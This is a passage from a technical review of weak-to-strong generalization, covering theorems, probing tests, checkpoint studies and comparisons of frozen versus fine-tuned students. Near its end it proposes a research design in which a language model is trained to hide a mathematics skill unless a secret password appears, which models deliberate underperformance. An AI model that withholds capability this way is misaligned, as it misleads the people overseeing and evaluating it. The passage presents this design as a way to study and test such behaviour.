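2. The supervisor scores x. The procedure clips the score to a small range around zero, ±1/log d, and calls the result r.
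3. The procedure replaces r with the label y = r × e^r.
4. Every neuron in the student, whatever its task, moves in the direction that increases the student's output on x, by an amount proportional to y.
5. The procedure rescales each neuron's weights to length 1 and returns to step 1.

Step 3 strengthens the signal. Since r × e^r = r + r² + r³/2 + …, the new label includes the square of the score. Awano and Suzuki assume that the target curve is even, or symmetric around zero. The square of such a curve is correlated with t² even if the curve itself is not. The signal is then proportional to z instead of z³, or 0.1 instead of 0.001 in the example.

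A constant fraction of the student's target neurons provably align with θ after about s^(3/2) weak labels. Training the supervisor took about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) correct labels. For d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the student needs 1,000 weak labels, while the supervisor needed 10 billion correct ones.

The two procedures differ in more than whether their labels are weak or correct, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. Awano and Suzuki give enough related results to separate the causes of the gap. For instance, they mention a method by Chen and Meka (2020) that also transforms the labels but uses inputs from all d dimensions.

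| Procedure | Inputs | Labels | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, neurons start anywhere | All d dimensions | Correct | d^(p−1) = 10¹² |
| Supervisor, neurons start in V | All d dimensions | Correct | d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) = 10¹⁰ |
| Chen and Meka's method | All d dimensions | Correct, transformed | d = 10⁴ |
| Student | Almost all within V | Weak, transformed | s^(3/2) = 10³ |

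The student and supervisor differ by a factor of ten million. Transformed labels can provide a factor of about a million without any weak supervisor, and sampling inputs from V accounts for the remaining factor of about ten. The student also doesn't reduce the number of correct labels needed, because its 1,000 weak labels are in addition to the correct labels used to train its supervisor.

The theorem also doesn't show weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense. The student's guaranteed accuracy in finding θ is no better than its supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the supervisor because it also keeps its features for other tasks, which the specialized supervisor never had. On the target task alone, the theorem is consistent with a PGR of zero. The student might do better if the supervisor's neurons deviated from θ mainly in directions outside V, since those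 deviations would not show up on inputs from V. This would be the same kind of gain as in the projection example, but Awano and Suzuki don't prove it.

### What a head would need

If this student were frozen at the start and only a head were trained, its features for the target task would be those of neurons pointing in random directions within V, making it a random-feature network on 100 coordinates. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, worked out how many labels are enough in this kind of problem, in the limit of a very wide network. The number depends on an *effective dimension*, which is d if the inputs spread evenly in all directions and falls to the dimension of the relevant subspace if the inputs are concentrated there. To fit a curve of degree 4, the head needs a number of labels that is roughly the fourth power of the effective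 dimension, which is 10¹⁶ for evenly spread inputs and 10⁸ for inputs from V.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, reach the same order of magnitude in a related setting. They first train a network's features to depend only on the relevant r-dimensional subspace, then retrain the head for a new task in that subspace. If the new task is a polynomial of degree p, about r^p labels and r^p neurons are enough. They add that no method can learn every such polynomial from fewer labels.

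The target here is much simpler than that, because it varies along only one direction. Feature learning can exploit this by turning its neurons towards θ. A head on randomly oriented neurons can't, and has to determine the coefficients of millions of functions separately. So the head needs about 100 million labels where the student needs about 1,000. (The 1,000 labels only find the direction, but fitting a curve along a known direction takes few more.)

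If the student has enough neurons, a head on its initial features can express the target, but the head can't learn it from few labels. Training the features makes that possible. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect that experiments with frozen features can underestimate what weak supervision achieves.

How much training the features matters in practice depends on the inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues compared trained two-layer networks to heads trained on random features, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both did about equally well on the original pictures. As they added noise to the fine detail, which spread the inputs' variance over many more directions, the heads got worse much faster than the trained networks. If pretraining has already concentrated the last-layer features in the directions a task needs, training only a head may work almost as well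 as training the features too.

### Keeping and losing other features

Training the features also puts the student's other abilities at risk. Awano and Suzuki prove that their procedure limits the damage. For a neuron that belongs to another task k, the loss of alignment with its own direction θ_k is at most of the order of

overlap + ε + χ/√s

where the overlap is the squared length of the part of the neuron's weights that lies in V, ε is the error in the student's alignment with the target direction, and χ is the number of target neurons times the weight of task k, divided by the number of task-k neurons times the weight of the target task. The theorem requires χ to be small, so the other task needs a larger group of neurons, a smaller weight in the reward, or both.

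They then prove that standard supervised fine-tuning, which trains the same student on correct, untransformed labels for the target task with inputs from all d dimensions, can destroy the same features. They show how the damage happens in a simulation with d = 1,024, s = 128, p = 4 and two tasks whose directions have an alignment of 0.3.

A target neuron typically starts with an alignment of about 0.09 with θ₁, the target direction, because it points in a random direction in V. A neuron already trained for the second task points along θ₂, so its alignment with θ₁ is 0.3. In standard fine-tuning, alignment grows at a rate proportional to its cube, and 0.3³ is about 40 times 0.09³. The second task had eight times as many neurons, which makes each one's update about eight times weaker if the tasks have equal weight, but their alignment with θ₁ still initially grows about five times as fast.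 They can therefore reach θ₁ before the target neurons do, and they then no longer represent θ₂. This risk increases with the similarity of the tasks. In the weak-to-strong procedure, alignment grows at a rate proportional to itself, so a head start does not compound in this way.

The simulation agreed with this. After 10,000 weak labels, the target neurons with a suitable start had an alignment of about 0.95 with θ₁, and the second group kept an alignment of about 1 with θ₂. After 20 million correct labels, standard fine-tuning had not yet aligned the target neurons, while neurons from the second group had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with θ₁. (Awano and Suzuki did not train the supervisor in this simulation. They built it from the true direction and curve with a little noise added.)

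The two procedures differ in where the inputs come from and how the labels are transformed, as well as in who supplies the labels, so comparing them doesn't show that weak labels protect features or that correct labels destroy them. A better comparison would use correct labels with the student's own inputs and the same transformation. Correct labels would presumably preserve the features at least as well as weak ones, because the supervisor's errors only loosen the bounds in the proof. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that other forms of fine-tuning, such as those that penalize changes to the weights, could probably avoid the forgetting.

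The protection depends on the target curve being even. Otherwise the transformed labels pull every neuron towards θ₁ at a constant rate, regardless of its alignment, and the other tasks' features are gradually lost. The theorem also doesn't cover the output layer, which the procedure leaves untrained. Awano and Suzuki note that fitting this layer to the supervisor's scores would push the output weights for the other tasks to zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. The student would then still have the features for those tasks but would not use them.

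### Is finding the direction elicitation or learning?

Awano and Suzuki call their result the elicitation of latent knowledge, and a rough count of information supports that description. Specifying a direction in s dimensions closely enough for an alignment of 0.9 means choosing among about 2.3^s possibilities, which takes about 1.2 bits per dimension. With d = 10,000, finding θ from nothing takes about 12,000 bits. If V is already known and has 100 dimensions, finding θ takes about 120 bits. Pretraining has then supplied 99% of the information, and the weak labels supply the remaining 1%. A model that needs so little help could reasonably be said to have nearly known the answer.

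The case for calling it learning is that the student did not have those last 120 bits before training. It had no preference for θ over any other direction in V. If the supervisor had been trained on a different task, with a direction θ′ in the same subspace and the same curve, the same procedure would have led the student to θ′ just as readily. Knowing V does not help the student tell θ from other directions in it, so if the supervisor points to a wrong direction in V, the student will learn that one.

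Both descriptions are accurate, because they answer different questions. The count of bits measures how much information a supervisor must supply to bring out the ability. But someone relying on the student to correct its supervisor needs to know whether pretraining favours the true direction over the supervisor's mistaken one. In this model, it does so only for mistakes that point out of the subspace V. If the supervisor has learned a slightly wrong direction within V, such as one that rewards replies for sounding accurate, the student's prior knowledge does not pull the student back towards the true one.

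## How to test whether the knowledge was already in the features

When a head on a frozen network beats its supervisor, the score alone doesn't show whether the weak labels selected a concept or taught one. Language researchers had much the same argument about probes trained on correct labels. Around 2016, several groups began using probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, and the probes soon scored so well that it was unclear what the scores meant. The tests from that argument can also be used on heads trained on weak labels, though most need some changes.

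### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that the features encode grammar, or only that the probe has learned the task. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it appeared. A probe could do well on this task only by memorizing the assignments. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

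| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo's features encode, since the same probe did nearly as well on random tags. The linear probe is more selective, but it still got 71% of the random tags right. Those tags can't have been in ELMo's features beforehand, so even a linear head on frozen features learned a great deal from its labels.

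Selectivity depends on the features as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, a linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second, apparently because individual words are harder to identify in the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the pretrained one. A control task therefore measures how easily a particular head can memorize from particular features, so a control result from one network can't be reused for another.

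Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for a probe's accuracy, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on ten shufflings of the labels. On a parity task, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate and the control probes stayed at about 50%. This test is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's because memorizing shuffled labels doesn't help a probe with new sequences.

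For weak supervision, the control needs an arbitrary task and a supervisor that is partly wrong about it. One could toss a coin for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and define the task as telling the "heads" categories from the "tails". A supervisor trained until it is about as accurate on this task as on a real one would then label photographs to train a head on frozen DINO features. This student might well beat its supervisor, because photographs of the same category lie close together in feature space and a head on 768 features can split 1,000 tight clusters into nearly any two groups. But it could only have learned the results of the coin tosses from the supervisor's labels. If a student improves on its supervisor no more on a real task than on a control like this, the improvement is no evidence that pretraining had given it the real task's concept.

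### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the network with one that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman tried this in 2018 and found that probes tagged parts of speech almost as accurately on untrained networks as on trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data. In Hewitt and Liang's own comparison, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer.

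Hewitt and Liang's untrained network was only partly untrained. Its layers that combine words into a context were random, but it took ELMo's pretrained word vectors as input. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so those vectors already contained much of the information needed to predict it. The comparison therefore isolates only what ELMo learned about context. Context matters more for finding the grammatical link between two words, and on that task the trained first layer scored 89.7%, compared with 79.9% for the untrained network.

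A weak-to-strong experiment can test this by training the same kind of head on the same weak labels twice, once on a pretrained network and once on a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. The random network is needed as a baseline because students with random features can recover most of the performance gap without any pretraining. The comparison should use the students' accuracies rather than their performance gap recovered (PGR), because the two networks have different ceilings. It should also be repeated with different amounts of data, because if pretraining made the concept easy to read from the features, the pretrained student's lead should be largest when labels are scarce.

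### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this dependence on data into a single score. Suppose Alice has inputs and their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the *online code*, Alice and Bob proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, at log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels.
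2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If it guesses on the first 100 and then gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the total code length is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it guesses on the first 800 and then does equally well, the total is about 830 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the longer code shows that the probe got much more of its information from the labels.

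Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the features encode the random tags better. But the code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits), as expected if the features encode the real tags better. On the first context layer, the difference was larger, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes on the word vectors. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the sizes, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

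They also compared ELMo with a version whose context layers were random. Encoding the labels of phrases, such as noun phrases, took 570 kilobits with the trained first layer and 1,081 with the random one. It took 1,149 with the word vectors alone, so randomly mixing in context shortened the code very little, while training ELMo nearly halved it.

Weak labels complicate the measurement. If a supervisor gets 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, each label takes at least 0.72 bits to encode on average, even when the head can predict every correct answer, because it cannot predict the mistakes. Labels from a supervisor with a simple bias can take far fewer. If the supervisor always prefers the longer of two chat replies, and length is easy to read from the features, its labels need almost no bits after the first few. A short code for the weak labels therefore shows only that the supervisor's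 rule is readable from the features, not that the rule is right. To find out whether the truth was readable, researchers need the code length of the correct labels, which they have in an experiment but not in the situation the experiment imitates.

### The objection that features add no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the question behind these tests was confused. Processing data can lose information but can't add any, so the features a network computes from a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less if every sentence gets different features, because the sentence could then in principle be reconstructed from them. Features are long lists of real numbers, and two sentences will almost never have exactly the same list, so the features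 of BERT, the language model studied in the paper, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's choice between features that encode the structure and a probe that learns the task "a false dichotomy". In their view, the best probe is the most accurate one, however large, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the features. They also object to control tasks, whose ideal solution is a lookup table, because these tasks penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

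The argument also holds for images. A random network that gives every photograph different features preserves all the information in the photograph about a dog's breed. If "the knowledge is in the features" means only that the features contain the information, it is true of nearly every network, trained or not, and no measurement could distinguish selecting from learning.

The experiments in the same paper show why a different meaning is needed. As a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's features can't contain less information than these vectors, because one could recover each word from BERT's features and look up its vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less part-of-speech information from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the recovery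 step from limited data. The probes had measured how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define and study this difficulty, and code length is one way to define it.

Their comparison also has a practical weakness with any baseline, because it estimates the difference in information from the difference between two probes' losses. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error is small when both probes fit their data about equally well. So if someone tunes the learning rate for a pretrained network and reuses it for a random one, part of the measured gap may come from the tuning.

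The tests can measure how easily a head can read a concept from the frozen features, compared with features that lack the relevant pretraining. No particular number of labels separates elicitation from learning.

### Testing at each stage of pretraining

The developers of some open language models publish *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of pretraining. Yao and colleagues used hundreds of them to find out when weak-to-strong generalization appears. They also proved a theorem about why it might need pretraining.

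In the theorem, the correct answer for an input x is f(v\*·x), the supervisor computes f(v_weak·x), and the student computes f(w·x), where v\*, v_weak and w are unit vectors in d dimensions. The curve f has no overall linear or quadratic trend (z³ − 3z is an example), so a student that starts far from v\* gets almost no signal. The inputs vary more along one direction, v, than along the others, which all have equal variance. Pretraining finds the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled inputs, which approximates v, and the student starts there. Training on the weak labels only determines which of the two opposite directions along that line the student uses.

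A random start has an alignment with v\* of only about 1/√d. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that a student starting there makes essentially no progress when the number of labels is proportional to d, even if every label is correct. If pretraining puts the student within a region where its alignment with v\* is at least some constant τ, they prove that after T steps

average of ‖w − v\*‖² ≤ k(2 − 2τ) + (1 − k)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²) + a term that vanishes as d grows

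where k = (1 − δμ/d)^T shrinks as training goes on. Here δ sets the learning rate, G bounds the size of the gradients, μ measures how strongly the true loss pulls the student towards v\*, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can change the average gradient. With long training and a small learning rate, what remains is 2φ²/μ², which depends on the supervisor's bias.

This is a bound on the student's distance from the truth, and it doesn't always show that the student beats its supervisor. The proof rests on the fact that, inside the region,

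(gradient of the weak loss)·(w − v\*) ≥ μD² − φD

where D is the distance from w to v\*. If the supervisor's own direction lies in the region, the gradient there is zero, because the supervisor fits its own labels perfectly. The supervisor's distance is then at most φ/μ. The bound on the student's squared distance never falls below 2φ²/μ², which is at least twice the supervisor's, so it can't establish a gain. It can when the supervisor lies outside the region, since the student stays inside.

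The proof's guarantee covers only a region within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v\* for three example curves, although simulations suggest that about 50 degrees can be enough. In one simulation, the supervisor's alignment with the truth was 0.5. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 did better than the supervisor, but they were already closer to the truth before they saw any weak labels. A case where the pretraining direction had an alignment of only 0.4 is more informative, because the student started out worse than its supervisor and ended up better, provided the learning rate was suitable.

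Averaging may explain this. If the student's and supervisor's errors are unrelated, and their directions have alignments of 0.4 and 0.5, the direction halfway between them has an alignment of about 0.58, higher than either. In that case pretraining and the weak labels each supplied part of the answer, so the gain would be partly elicitation and partly learning. With very long training, the student's error drifted back towards the supervisor's.

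The theorem trains w, which is inside f, so the student's feature itself changes. It is not a theorem about heads on frozen networks.

### What the checkpoints show

In their language-model study, Yao and colleagues trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on labels from a finished model of about a billion parameters from the same family. The tasks were to predict which of two chat replies is more harmless and which is more helpful, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples for each task. They say they report the accuracy of a linear head on a frozen backbone, but elsewhere they describe the same models as fine-tuned, so it isn't entirely clear that only the head was trained.

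The students did poorly at the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia. Their accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, though it still fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition.

They also trained a linear probe on the last layer's features at each checkpoint, using correct labels, and compared its accuracy with the student's over the first 50 checkpoints. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the students' accuracy that each measure explains. The last column uses the model's ordinary evaluation loss instead of the probe.

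| Model and task | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that linear separability predicts weak-to-strong performance better than evaluation loss. This holds clearly for Pythia but less clearly for OLMo. On OLMo's helpfulness task the two measures predict equally well, and on its harmlessness task loss is slightly better by rank correlation (0.47 against 0.39, ignoring sign). The paper's very small p-values probably also overstate the evidence, because neighbouring checkpoints come from the same training run and are nearly the same network.

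The study does show that size, architecture and early stopping alone can't explain the later students' gains. The early checkpoints have the same architecture and number of features as the late ones, and they received labels from the same supervisor, so pretraining must contribute something to the gains.

The correlation between the student's accuracy and the probe's doesn't show what pretraining contributes. If the network was frozen, the student and the probe are both linear heads on the same features, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct ones. The probe's accuracy is then roughly the student's ceiling, and anything that makes the features better for the task will raise both scores. They would rise whether pretraining had stored the concept of a harmless reply or had only produced features from which a head could learn it more easily. A student trained on an early checkpoint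 may fail simply because its ceiling is below the supervisor's accuracy. Comparing checkpoints by how many labels a head needs would be more informative, but fully separating the two explanations requires control over what the network saw in pretraining.

### Testbeds where the truth is known

Researchers do have that control in a synthetic experiment. Charikar and colleagues built one to test their misfit theorem.

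1. They drew a random five-layer network that turns 8 input numbers into 16 features. These are the *true* features, and every task is a random weighted sum of them.
2. They pretrained a two-layer network (the weak one) and an eight-layer network (the strong one) on ten such tasks, with 2,000 examples of each, and froze both.
3. They drew 100 new tasks and, for each, trained a head on the weak network with 2,000 correct labels.
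4. The weak model labelled 2,000 fresh inputs, and they trained a head on the strong network with those labels.

In another version, they gave the student the true features. In a third, they skipped pretraining and made both networks by adding random noise to the true network's weights, with five times as much noise for the weak one. In all three versions, the student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equaled the misfit. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the misfit theorem for a loss based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and supported it with synthetic experiments.

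Charikar and colleagues then swapped the two networks' roles, so the one with better features supervised the other. Misfit now matched how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, because the eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, making the larger network the weaker of the two. A large misfit can therefore accompany a gain in accuracy or an equally large drop, and someone without correct answers couldn't tell which from the misfit alone.

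These experiments don't separate selection from learning, because every test task was new to both networks. Pretraining on ten tasks directly constrains at most ten of the sixteen dimensions of the true features, so on average about three eighths of a new task's squared weight lies in directions that no pretraining task involved. The student always had to get the right combination of features from its labels, and the experiments show only that better features help it do so.

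A small change to the design would test the difference directly, by planting a concept in one network's pretraining and withholding it from another's.

1. Choose two concepts, A and B, neither of which is a combination of the other pretraining tasks.
2. Pretrain one network on the shared tasks plus A, and an otherwise identical network on the shared tasks plus B. Freeze both.
3. Train a supervisor on A, and train a head on each network with the same weak labels. Repeat with B.
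4. Vary the number of weak labels from a handful to thousands, and record each student's error.

Each network has one planted concept and one withheld concept. If the gain depends on stored knowledge, each student should do much better on its planted concept, especially with few labels. A network that happens to be better overall can't produce this pattern by itself. If the gain comes from denoising, both students should gain about equally on both concepts. The effect could be large, as it was in the earlier example of a student with one dominant feature equal to the truth.

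Withholding a concept from pretraining doesn't guarantee its absence from the features, because a wide enough network can express many functions it was never trained on. Training heads on correct labels would show how readable the withheld concept is from the features. A third network, pretrained on the supervisor's mistaken version of A, would also be useful. If its student ends up with the mistaken version, that would confirm that training a head selects whatever pretraining made prominent, whether or not it is true.

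For language models, researchers can set up a similar test by hiding a capability they know the model has. For example, they might train a model to solve mathematics problems only when the prompt contains a secret password, and to answer badly otherwise. If weak labels restore the skill without the password, they have elicited it. The matching control is a model that never acquired the skill. Without the password, however, a frozen network may never compute the right answer, so its features may not contain that answer in readable form even though the weights can still produce it. A head would then fail where full fine-tuning succeeds, and its failure wouldn't show that the knowledge was missing from the model.

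| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the features | Almost nothing, since random networks pass too | Whether a head can find the concept |
| Control task: the student gains more on the real task than on an arbitrary one | That the student would gain as much on any labelling | Whether pretraining supplied the concept or something that goes along with it |
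| Untrained network: the pretrained student does better on the same weak labels | That architecture, stopping time and denoising explain the whole gain | What pretraining contributed |
| Description length: correct labels need fewer bits than with an untrained network | That the head needed as much information from its labels as it would have without pretraining | Where elicitation ends and learning begins |
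| Pretraining stage: the gain appears partway through | That size and architecture are enough | Whether pretraining stored the concept or made it easier to learn |
| Synthetic regression, as run so far: gain matches misfit | That the larger network is always the better student | Selection or learning, since every test task is new |
| Planted concept: the student gains with it and not without it | That the weak labels supplied the concept by themselves | Whether large pretrained networks behave in the same way |
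| Hidden capability: weak labels restore it | That the labels had to teach the skill | Whether capabilities that nobody hid on purpose are as easy to bring out |

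## Frozen and fully trained networks compared on the same weak labels

The theorems can't show whether a frozen student and a fine-tuned one behave alike, because each covers one kind of training under assumptions that real networks meet only roughly. Burns and colleagues tested this directly by training the same student language models both ways, and their results contain some support for both sides of the dispute.

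### Similar trends

For the frozen version, Burns and colleagues trained only linear heads on both the supervisors and the students. They allowed up to 200 passes through the data, compared with 2 for fine-tuning, and in both cases used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. They describe the trends in accuracy with student size as qualitatively similar to those from fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results.

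Two things weaken this evidence. The frozen supervisors were also heads, so their labels differed from those used to train the fine-tuned students. The comparison also covers only language classification, where fine-tuned students did best. Their PGR there rose with the student's size and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew, and on predicting which ChatGPT reply people would prefer, it was usually about 0.1. Similar trends in language classification don't show whether experiments with heads would have revealed the falling or low PGR in the other two settings.

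The two training methods that Burns and colleagues first tried on heads later helped in fine-tuning. One is the *confidence loss*, which mixes the weak label with the student's current answer. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, the method rounds the student's answer up to 100%. With a mixing weight of 0.75, the training target becomes 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%. The student can therefore stay confident in an answer that contradicts the weak label. In fine-tuning with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

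The other method is *bootstrapping*, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, that model labels data for an even larger one, and so on up to the full-sized student. With fine-tuning, bootstrapping clearly helped on chess, helped a little on language tasks and did not help with predicting preferences.

Heads were useful for finding ideas, but two successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many ideas worked with heads and then failed in fine-tuning. At least one family of ideas, simpler confidence losses that only push the student's probabilities away from 50%, looked helpful with heads but generally did worse than the mixed version in fine-tuning.

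### What weak labels do to the features

In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues compared combinations of training and labels, averaging the results over a subset of the language tasks. Three of the combinations matter most here.

| What they trained | Labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A head on the pretrained features | Correct | 72% |
| The whole network, then a new head on the changed features | Weak for the network, correct for the head | 78% |
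| The whole network | Correct | 82% |

Even with correct labels, the head scores ten points below full fine-tuning. Surprisingly, the middle row shows that fine-tuning on the weak labels, some of which were wrong, changed the features so that a new head could read the true answer from them more accurately than before. This closed 60% of the gap, since (78 − 72)/(82 − 72) = 0.6. An experiment with a frozen network could not have found this, because its features cannot change.

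The 78%, like the 72%, measures what the features contain. It is not a weak-to-strong score, because training the final head required correct labels, which a weak supervisor cannot provide.

Part of the rise might also be automatic. The fine-tuned student's own output layer is a linear head on the changed features, so the best head on those features must be at least as accurate as the student. If the student already scored above 72%, a new head trained on enough data would too. Comparing the new head with the student itself is more informative, and the new head was noticeably more accurate. The true concept was easier to read from the student's features than the student's answers would suggest, and its output layer, which had to match the weak labels, didn't make full use of them.

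Burns and colleagues suggest exploiting this by first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then applying weak-to-strong methods designed for heads. The second stage would have to find the right head without correct labels, so the 78% is roughly its upper limit.

### Making a concept salient, or teaching it

Burns and colleagues describe the change as an increase in *salience*, roughly how prominent a concept is inside the model. On that description, the network already had the concept and fine-tuning brought it to the last layer. But the same numbers could come from a network that learned something new, as Oh and colleagues' student did from random starting weights.

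Two other results from the same paper favour salience, at least for large models. In the first, Burns and colleagues gave models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without training them, on seven language tasks. Small models did badly, but the largest were competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples are far too few to teach a model science or ethics, so the largest models must have already known most of what those tasks required. The prompt changed the features that the network computed for each question, but not its weights. A head trained on features from a poor prompt can therefore miss knowledge that the same frozen network would show with a better prompt.

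In the second result, a student first learned to predict the text of chat conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst, before it received any weak labels about which replies people prefer. This step used no preferences, yet it improved weak-to-strong performance. Some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models, which could have leaked information about what a good reply looks like. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit of changing the features comes from exposure to relevant text, regardless of the labels.

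The 78% may not be due to the weak labels, because fine-tuning on them also exposes the network to the task's texts. A useful control would fine-tune the same network on the same texts with labels for an unrelated question, then train a head for the original task. If that head also reached 78%, the weak labels would not explain the improvement. Training a head on each layer of the pretrained network would also help. If a head on a middle layer already reached 78%, that would mean fine-tuning had mostly moved existing information to the end of the network.

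Without those controls, elicitation seems the better description for the largest models because they did so well with five examples. For smaller models, the question is open.

### An older result about biased training

Research on image classifiers had already found networks whose features were better than their predictions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies data in which an irrelevant clue nearly always agrees with the right answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, 95% of the training pictures show a water bird in front of water or a land bird in front of land. A network trained on them relies heavily on the background and does badly on the exceptions.

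Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the trained network and replaced its output layer with one trained on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination a network handles worst, rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading clue is gender. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, because the clue the new head had stopped using was usually right.

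The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have had good bird features before it saw any of the biased data. To avoid this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch in a second experiment, using pictures made of two halves. The top half was an easy clue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was the object to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always agreed during training, the networks relied on the digit alone and got 0% right on the worst combination of digit and object, but a new head could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. With photographs of cars and trucks in the bottom half, the new head was much less accurate unless the two halves sometimes disagreed in training.

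In that experiment, the network learned a feature during training that it didn't use in its answers. Burns and colleagues point out that this resembles the 78% result. But a label of "coat" in these pictures was always correct and merely had two possible explanations. A weak label can be wrong, and then the label and the true concept push the features in different directions. The image experiments make it plausible that flawed supervision can build good features, but they don't test wrong labels.

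### When fine-tuning damages the features

Training the features can also make them worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A network with three adjustable numbers is enough to show the effect. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by v to get its prediction. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature is perfect. But x₂ is zero in every training example.

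1. If one trains only the head, v goes to 1. The prediction is x₁ + x₂, which is right everywhere.
2. If one trains everything, with v starting at 0, then v and b₁ grow together until v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps this happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Meanwhile b₂ stays at 1, because inputs with x₂ = 0 give it no reason to move. The final prediction is x₁ + 0.79x₂.
3. If one trains the head first and then everything, v starts the second stage at 1. The error is already zero, so nothing moves and the prediction stays right.

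The fully trained network is perfect on inputs like those in training and wrong on any input with a nonzero x₂. Stopping earlier wouldn't have helped, because v climbs steadily from 0 and never exceeds 0.79. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, fine-tuning has some error on inputs outside the range of the training data throughout training, whereas a head trained alone has none.

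They then compared the three procedures on real image networks, using six training datasets and ten test sets whose images differed in kind from the training images. In one test, the network learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears.

| Training | Average accuracy on images like those in training | Average accuracy on shifted images |
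|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

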